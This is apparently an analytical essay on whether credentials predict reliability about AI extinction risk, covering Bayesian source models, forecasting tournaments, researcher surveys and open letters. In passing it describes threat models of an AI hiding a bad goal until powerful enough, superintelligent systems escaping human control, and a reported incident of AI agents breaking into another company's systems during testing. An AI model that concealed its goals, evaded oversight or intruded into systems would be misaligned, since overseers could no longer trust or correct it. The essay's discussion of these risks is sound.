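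The source reliability model may explain the difference. People who rated the surprising claims themselves gave them an average of 2.96 out of 10 in the first sample and 4.31 in the second, which means the online workers in the second sample found them less surprising. If we roughly treat those ratings as probabilities and start the speaker's reliability at 0.45, as in the earlier example, reliability should fall by about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale in the first sample and 0.4 in the second. Although 0.45 wasn't chosen to fit these data, it is an assumed value, so the match could be partly luck.

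A further experiment with 416 people tested whether the loss of trust extends to a speaker's other claims. Michael the nurse first recommended either valium or drinks for a cough, then said that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants rated only the second claim, and found it 0.64 points less convincing after the valium remark than after the sensible one (*d* = 0.38). Some of Yudkowsky's claims similarly made the mathematicians described earlier doubt the rest. The experiment suggests that people readily judge one claim by another from the same speaker, but that one odd remark has a fairly modest effect.

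People can find a claim less convincing once they learn that it came from an unreliable source. In two experiments, with 99 and 79 participants, people rated how convincing a claim was, then rated it again after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.84 points in the first experiment and 2.23 in the second, while an unreliable source lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73. Collins and colleagues took this as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, meaning that they count such a source's word as evidence for the opposite.

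If people do the same with Yudkowsky, they are mistakenly going below their prior because an unqualified person agrees with a claim. But the result has two other possible explanations. Participants first rated the claim after reading it as a flat statement, so they may have given it some credit, as they would a stranger's assertion. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove that credit, which is the correct fall from 12% to 6% in the earlier table, not a fall below the prior. The question was also "How convincing is the claim?", and a person can find a claim less convincing from a bad source without thinking it less likely to be true. A cleaner test would first ask how likely it is that valium helps a cough, before presenting this as anyone's claim.

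The example also combines ignorance with a motive. A drug addict has an obvious reason to recommend valium, so people's reaction to him is weak evidence of how they would react to someone who only lacks credentials.

### How close people come to Bayes' rule

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a Bayesian model that separates a speaker's expertise from his trustworthiness. In this kind of model, an inexpert speaker has random beliefs, while an untrustworthy one says the opposite of what he believes. A missing degree is evidence about a speaker's expertise, not his trustworthiness. In two experiments, participants rated claims that an expert had supported, and their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the model.

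A Bayesian model's fit to people's judgements is more impressive when the experimenters can't adjust the model afterwards. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied arguments that reject a proposal because Hitler favoured it. They asked participants for the relevant probabilities and calculated what each set of answers implied. Over three experiments, people's judgements of the argument responded to the factors that should matter on the Bayesian analysis, and the researchers described the results as the first quantitative support for that approach that didn't depend on adjustable parameters. Oaksford and Hahn also found that a source reliability model accounted well for how an ad hominem attack changed belief in a conclusion.

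People had seemed worse at weighing evidence in older experiments. In a typical one, a participant watches the experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and judges which of several possible bags it is. Participants usually change their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggested that they may not fully trust the experimenter, with some justification, since the supposedly random draws are usually fixed in advance. Suppose the bag is equally likely to be 80% red or 20% red, and the first chip is red. A participant who trusts the draw should be 80% sure that the bag is the mostly red one. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the draw was fixed and gives no information about the bag, she should be 68% sure.

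People who barely react to a warning about AI may be updating too little, or they may be updating correctly on a source they hardly trust. We can't tell which from their final opinion alone. Distrust is a fair explanation, but a theorist who is free to choose how much distrust to assume can use it to justify almost any small update.

A different weakness of the dialogue experiments is that they often ask what a character *should* believe, and people may answer more sensibly for the character than for themselves. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that mood and distraction also affect what persuades people. Someone reading that AI might kill everyone she knows is unlikely to be as calm as a student judging claims about an energy drink.

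Even a participant who applied Bayes' rule perfectly could be badly wrong about AI, because her conclusion would depend on how reliable she already thought the source was. Experimenters choose sources whose relative merits are obvious, such as *Science* and a junk email, but the AI dispute is partly about which sources are reliable. Two readers may disagree about how reliable a professor of computer science is on the risk of catastrophe, and experiments on readers cannot settle who is right, because that depends on how well people with such credentials have judged AI.

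## Forecasting records: whether credentials predict accuracy about AI

A computer science professor's opinion of AI risk deserves more weight the more often people like her have been right about similar questions. Nobody can check yet whether she is right about AI risk, but psychologists have studied what makes experts reliable in other fields, and forecasting researchers have recorded how well AI experts predicted smaller developments in AI.

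### What makes an expert reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They looked for where they disagreed and found little. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Her environment must be regular enough to contain signs of what will happen next, and she must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

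Nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. Sick babies show early signs, and nurses soon learn whether they were right. A stock trader may have as much experience without any such skill, because a share's price already reflects whatever the public knows about it.

Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of expert someone is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure afterwards. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise is real but emerges only under specific conditions.

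People who build AI systems meet these conditions in much of their daily work, since they can change how a model is trained and soon see whether the model improved. Nobody meets them for the AI risk claim, because no one has watched machines far more capable than people either escape human control or stay under it, and so no one has learned which signs predict which outcome.

Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern fractionated expertise, and they think it is normal. Auditors, for example, can be experts on accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A professional, or anyone watching her, has trouble telling where her skill ends. Knowing how to make a model more accurate may likewise be of little help to an engineer in judging whether a much more capable one would deceive her.

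Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, so his predictions came true. Years of good behaviour by an AI could falsely reassure researchers if, as Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010, an AI with a bad goal would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A sceptic can fairly reply that this also makes the claim very hard to test.

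This is a reason to rate the researcher's reliability lower, which in the earlier model removed most of her advantage over Yudkowsky. It doesn't make Yudkowsky more reliable, since he had no feedback on the question either and had less practice with the systems that existed.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an expert who reasons in explicit steps can do better because other people can check the steps. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts also struggled with long-range political forecasts, which they had time to think about. Kahneman and Klein report that his highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that the task is impossible for anyone. They argue that if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different,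 but nobody can say how.

If nobody can reliably predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree doesn't make his forecast less reliable than a professor's. But then his confident forecast of catastrophe should carry no weight, and neither should a professor's confident denial.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, seemed to show that AI experts were in the same position as Tetlock's experts. They used a database, assembled by researchers at Yudkowsky's own Institute, of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these predictions, 95 implied a date for human-level AI.

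Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to do well on repetitive problems that they can break into parts and get feedback on, and predicting human-level AI has almost none of these features. The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts added anything.

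The comparison was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The blog version of her note, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, explains that the public data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The misread column apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained hunch or an outsider's appeal to experts. An expert who gave a model or an argument would be in the other group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

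AI Impacts had sorted an edited version of the data by the predictor's background, and Armstrong calculated the percentages below for each group. AGI researchers are those working specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
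| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people with different backgrounds clearly made different predictions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between AGI researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI and those of other AI researchers at five years to at least sixty, depending on whether one compares the optimists or the pessimists in each group. This doesn't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers might have given early dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

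The spreadsheet error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's advice to give a non-expert no credit for reasons he didn't state. To judge his argument fairly, a reader can ask whether it would be more or less convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in 2022 in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast existential and catastrophic risks. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting short-term events. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

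The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference with a summary written by a language model, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. It also reports that months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap.

The experts with relevant credentials put the risk of human extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the skilled forecasters' 0.38%. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the AI risk claim because its advocates lack credentials. However, experts who agree to join a tournament on existential risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, so 3% may be too high for the field as a whole. The forecasters' estimate is about 1 in 260, which is low but not negligible for an event that would kill everyone.

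The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

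Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
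| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the questions overlap heavily. Anyone who expected fast progress in 2022 would have done better on all four, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI and made predictions about computing power that have since proved wrong.

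The experts' advantage may not have come from knowing more about AI, because experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate because AI did progress quickly.

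Qualifications may still have mattered. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a listener would have done better to consult a group than to choose one person by their qualifications.

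The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. They found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and concern about any of the long-term risks, including extinction.

This means neither side can claim that the better forecasters in this tournament shared its view of AI risk. But 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and many of them had nothing to do with AI, so a real relationship between accuracy and concern could have gone unnoticed.

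### Forecasts since 2025

Tetlock is also chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked them how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems.

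The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching in months the level that the median expert had expected to take about five years. The organizers wrote that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

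A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the score of 33% means five solved and the forecast of 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved. This is a fair reason not to read too much into one score, though the experts knew about the earlier models when they forecast 14%.

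*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a later survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

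Superforecasters were further off than experts in 2022 but seem to have changed their minds more since. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, they raised their average forecast by 0.39 levels in nine months, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. They also expected METR's measure to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. If they are right, the people with the forecasting record are now better judges of the pace of AI than the experts.

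Many individual enthusiasts, by contrast, have overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it lists is 37.2%. A listener therefore can't correct for the experts' caution by believing whoever predicts the fastest progress.

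Underestimating progress is also different from underestimating danger. An expert who learns that AI is improving faster than she expected should expect very capable systems sooner, and so be less confident that there is plenty of time to make them safe. But she hasn't learned whether those systems would be hard to control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of researchers, argues that their familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about it. The panel results suggest that they should put wider margins of error on those guesses.

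### Yudkowsky's own predictions

The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's record in 2022, after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

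Garfinkel considered two of Yudkowsky's predictions fairly clear failures. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Other examples depend more on interpretation. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few key insights and little computing power writing a program that improved itself and soon transformed the world. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Over the following decade, AI improved largely through enormous amounts of both, which Garfinkel thought fitted Hanson's side better,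 although Hanson hadn't foreseen modern methods either.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He admitted that it might be unfair to count what someone wrote at about twenty, and that he hadn't fully read some of the works he discussed. He gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post. He later added links to his reflections on what he had got right and wrong, and to a clarification about one of his technical criticisms.

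How much a list of failed predictions shows about a forecaster depends on whether it was cherry-picked. Suppose a good forecaster is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a guesser about 50%. If someone made only three predictions and all three failed, the likelihood ratio for their being a good forecaster rather than a guesser is 0.008 divided by 0.125, or about 1/16. If they made fifty, even a good forecaster would get about ten wrong, so a critic could almost certainly find three failures in either case, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1. A listener therefore can't use Garfinkel's list properly without some idea of how many other predictions Yudkowsky made.

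One of Yudkowsky's other forecasts turned out well. In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with him about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The tournament's experts gave 8.6% that year and its superforecasters gave 2.3%, so Yudkowsky, who has no degree, came closest. This is only one question, and he still thought the event unlikely, but a fair record would include the forecast.

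In each forecasting failure that Garfinkel lists, Yudkowsky was very confident in a dramatic story he had mostly worked out himself. That is a good reason to discount his near certainty of extinction, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the AI risk claim, which requires only that the chance be substantial. Garfinkel himself said that the risk deserved extremely serious attention, perhaps more than any other threat to humanity's survival, and that many other experts were very concerned about it.

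In 2023, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Yudkowsky was also confidently wrong in other fields. The critic cited his arguments about philosophical zombies (imagined beings physically identical to people but without consciousness), his denial that most animals are conscious, and a theory of rational choice he helped develop. Yudkowsky replied that the critic had misrepresented his argument about zombies, and objected that the post attacked him before presenting any evidence.

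A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky far too confident on all three subjects, but defended him on several details. The error about zombies was a subtle one. At least one serious philosopher had held a similar view of animals. And a specialist who reviewed a paper on the decision theory had been willing to see it published after revisions, which the commenter thought exceptional for work by people without formal training in philosophy. (The critic noted that another reviewer had rejected it.)

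No event will show who was right about zombies, so these disputes aren't strictly a track record. At most they show how far Yudkowsky's confidence exceeds that of people who have studied the same questions. If expertise is usually fractionated, his mistakes in the philosophy of mind are weak evidence about his knowledge of AI, but a habit of overconfidence is more likely to carry over. Another commenter objected that three examples from a long career couldn't show that he was frequently wrong, and someone replied that the examples were among the subjects he was best known for.

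### What a record adds to a degree

Some people in this dispute have built their reputations on forecasts more than on degrees. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that gives dates for successive advances in AI and includes an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. In 2026, they graded the predictions that had come due. Dated predictions let readers check an outsider's judgement without relying on credentials. Self-assigned grades deserve some caution because the forecasters decide how to score vague cases, but anyone who doubts the grades can repeat the exercise. Even perfect grades for the first year would mainly show that the forecasters understood how fast AI was improving.

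A good record is stronger evidence of reliability than a degree because it tests the person's judgement directly. In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of reliable people and 70% of unreliable people had a degree, so having one multiplies the odds of reliability by only 1.3, while lacking one divides them by three. Suppose someone without a degree gets eight out of ten forecasts right. If reliable people are right 80% of the time and unreliable people 50%, that record multiplies the odds by 6.9. Starting from even odds, and taking his lack of a degree into account, he is about 70% likely to be reliable, compared with 56% for a graduate whose record nobody has checked.

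A speaker's past forecasts need to resemble the question the listener cares about. Someone who has correctly predicted ten benchmark scores deserves trust about the eleventh, but whether a very capable AI would resist being shut down is a different kind of question. A degree in computer science has the same weakness, and neither more correct benchmark predictions nor more degrees would remove it.

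Even waiting until 2100 would barely help a listener choose between the tournament's two groups. Human extinction would favour the experts' figure by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. If humanity survives, the experts will have given that outcome 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%, a likelihood ratio of 0.97. A listener who had thought the two figures equally credible would then move from 50% to 49.3% for the experts' figure.

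Forecasts of some steps towards the catastrophe will be easier to score. In 2030, the tournament's organizers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom has affirmed it, that will be evidence for the experts' view of how quickly AI would advance, but it won't show whether the systems are safe.

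## Surveys and statements: what credentialed AI researchers believe

A critic can use credentials to argue against the AI risk claim without mentioning Yudkowsky's. In a September 2013 LessWrong thread, one critic argued that if AI risk really were a big problem, the people raising it would have "far more impressive and far more relevant accomplishments and credentials". He reasoned that experts notice dangers in their own fields, as astronomers do with dangers from space, and don't have to be altruists to care about something that would kill them too. If the danger were real, he concluded, the people who build AI would be the ones warning about it.

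The argument from missing experts is that if experts would have spoken up about a real danger, their silence is evidence that there isn't one. This is the strongest version of the credentials objection because it can lower a listener's estimate of the risk below her prior, which doubts about Yudkowsky himself cannot do.

### What missing experts imply about present ones

Suppose the chance of finding few expert endorsements is 0.3 if the AI risk claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so a listener who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and finds few endorsements moves to odds of 1 to 27, or about 4%.

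The same figures fix what she must do if she finds many endorsements. The chance of that is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, a ratio of 7, so her odds become 7 to 9 and her belief about 44%. Before she looks, she has an 84% chance of finding few and a 16% chance of finding many. By conservation of expected evidence, the two possible results have to average out to the belief she holds now:

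0.84 × 3.57% + 0.16 × 43.75% = 10%

Someone who starts at 10%, and would drop to 4% on finding few expert endorsements but stay at 10% on finding many, would end up at 4.6% on average, so she should have started there. Anyone who would lower their estimate on finding few endorsements must therefore be willing to raise it on finding many. The increase would also have to be much larger than the decrease, because the critic expects to find few.

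Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, answered the critic by asking him for predictions. He first asked whether Stephen Hawking would get involved with the university centres at Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity's survival, but withdrew the question because Hawking had just done so. He added that this had a negligible effect on his own estimates. He also asked whether the median researcher in a decent survey of mainstream AI people would expect human-level AI before or after 2100, but withdrew that question because he had inside information that the answer was well before. He then asked whether more or fewer prestigious scientists would take AI risk seriously in ten years, and whether the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Peter Norvig would concede within 25 years that AI was fairly likely within a century.

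The critic accepted none of these as a test. He also expected some form of AI before 2100 and granted that it carried some risk. In the world he was imagining, support would be so great that people would argue over whether to spend one billion or two. He added that his real reason for disbelief was that he saw no sound reasoning behind the claim, and that the lack of experts only explained how non-experts generally view it.

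Muehlhauser also listed a dozen things he expected to be true of highly credentialed people. Most would know very little about AI, would be aware only of the risks they happened to have heard of, and would not contact anyone who studied AI risk even if it worried them. In effect, he was arguing that the claim would lack expert support even if it were true. The critic replied that AI researchers do know about AI, and that Muehlhauser couldn't treat their rejection as a sign of his own superior judgement, because that rejection also made it less likely that he was right.

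The table shows what several views of experts imply for a listener who starts at 10%.

| View of experts | Chance of few endorsements if true | If false | Belief if few endorse | Belief if many endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They would notice a real danger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.6% | 44% |
| They seldom look into such dangers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% | 18% |
| They would notice, but false alarms also spread among them | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.5% | 21% |
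| Their opinions have nothing to do with the truth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

Under Muehlhauser's defence, in the second row, a lack of expert support is almost no evidence against the arguments, but expert support is also much weaker evidence for them. Supporters who explained away the experts' silence in 2013 therefore can't claim the full 44% now, nor can critics who relied on that silence dismiss endorsements as meaningless.

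Someone who moved to 3.6% in 2013 shouldn't jump to 44% when experts come to agree later, because their earlier silence still counts as evidence. Suppose that within about a decade, many experts would come to accept half of the real dangers they missed at first and a tenth of the false alarms. Their late agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises her estimate to about 16%. It should go higher if she thinks experts had a good reason for being late, and they did, since nobody in 2013 had a system that could hold a conversation, let alone do research.

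### What researchers answer when asked

Both sides in 2013 were partly guessing what AI researchers thought. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Grace, who led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate the survey.

The first survey round already counted against the critic. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. So within three years of the thread, the typical respondent did not think the risk was negligible. Some of the researchers who had stayed silent would have voiced some concern if asked.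 The critic could fairly answer that entering 5% on a form commits a researcher to nothing, and that few of these researchers were acting as if they believed it.

In the 2022 survey of 738 experts, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) mentions, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. The next year, AI Impacts expanded the sample from two venues to six and received answers from 2,778 people. Among the 1,321 who gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

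AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

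Whether these researchers endorse the AI risk claim depends on what counts as a substantial chance. Across all three versions of the extinction question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If 10% is substantial, about half of them accept the claim. The figures give little support to Yudkowsky's near certainty. People can cite the survey against both sceptics and MIRI, since a reader who averaged her own estimate with the median researcher's 10% would move up to 6% if she started at 2%, and down to about 53% if she started at 95%.

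Wording strongly affects the answers. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each participant saw one of three extinction questions. One asked about future AI advances in general, another about human inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. The median for loss of control was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. The two medians can't both be right, because extinction through loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific route probably made extinction easier to imagine.

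Forecasts of dates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 round, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), surveys capture the beliefs of people who know the technology directly, but different framings produce substantially different results. The 10% figure is therefore a sign that researchers think the risk is real, but its exact size is unreliable.

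### Who replies

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the latest round, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. It analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. Since they made up 51% of the replies, they would be 34% of the field. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would be 26% of it, and if they were half as likely, 68%. So with a strong response bias, a quarter of the field could make up half the replies, but the bias would have to be far stronger for the field to have almost no worried experts, as the 2013 critic believed.

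Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. These researchers have the closest view of the most capable systems, and many of them have recently signed warnings. The survey answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate most of the events that people now argue about.

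Surveys of self-selected audiences are much less reliable. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median answer to a similar question was about 50%, ten times the figure from researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

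Some surveys that people quote in this debate are about catastrophe rather than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A severe enough series of cyberattacks would qualify on financial losses alone. Someone could therefore agree with every figure in the study and still think extinction is impossible.

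### What the signatories signed

Public statements avoid the problem of non-response because everyone can see who signed. But readers often remember a statement as stronger than the text people signed.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the best-known statement in May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories call for making the prevention of human extinction from AI a global priority, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Over 350 experts and public figures signed, including Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names company leaders among the signatories, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or specific legal proposal. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it sincerely, since a 1% chance of extinction deserves priority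 too.

The statement still settles Muehlhauser's ten-year question. By September 2023, far more prestigious scientists were taking AI risk seriously in public than in 2013.

In July 2026, AI company staff and other researchers signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports over 1,250 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and describes them as begging the US government to slow AI down. The letter itself says, more cautiously, that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world doesn't yet have the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately. Someone could want that option without wanting to slow AI down now. The letter is good evidence that many insiders think progress might outrun safety measures, but weaker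 evidence about how likely they think extinction is.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) comes much closer to the argument that Yudkowsky and his colleagues made in 2010. Its more than 20 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer). The paper argues that AI systems able to do AI research could help build better successors. Because people can copy such systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now working on the most advanced AI. Years of progress might then take months or less. Humans might have little oversight of the process, which raises the risk that superintelligent systems permanently escape control and "act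 to marginalize humanity".

The paper calls the evidence for this feedback loop preliminary. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors signed in a personal capacity and accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They think governments should take the self-improvement argument seriously and prepare now, and they recommend auditors inside AI companies, mandatory reporting, and ways to limit the speed of progress or shut down dangerous experiments. The summary of the paper gives no probability of extinction.

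This almost directly answers a complaint from 2012, when critics saw Yudkowsky's expectation of rapid self-improvement as the idea of an amateur without technical results. Some of the most accomplished people in the field now consider a version of it plausible enough to warn heads of government, although "months or less" is a looser forecast than some of his were. Their warning doesn't show that he was right to be so confident. Asked about the chance that AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a decade, Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Both estimates are alarming, although survival is the more likely outcome under both.

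### Experts who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that he took no part in the September paper. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes him in a list of published estimates, with a p(doom) below 0.01% and the label "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". He argues, roughly, that AI has only the drives people design into it, and that engineers will make it controllable as they have made other machines reliable.

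A listener can examine this reason. It depends on developers being able to build what they intend, and on all of them wanting to. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, which is some evidence that developers can't always build what they intend. But the attack did limited damage, and engineers often learn to make a machine safe by watching it fail. Both points support LeCun's view.

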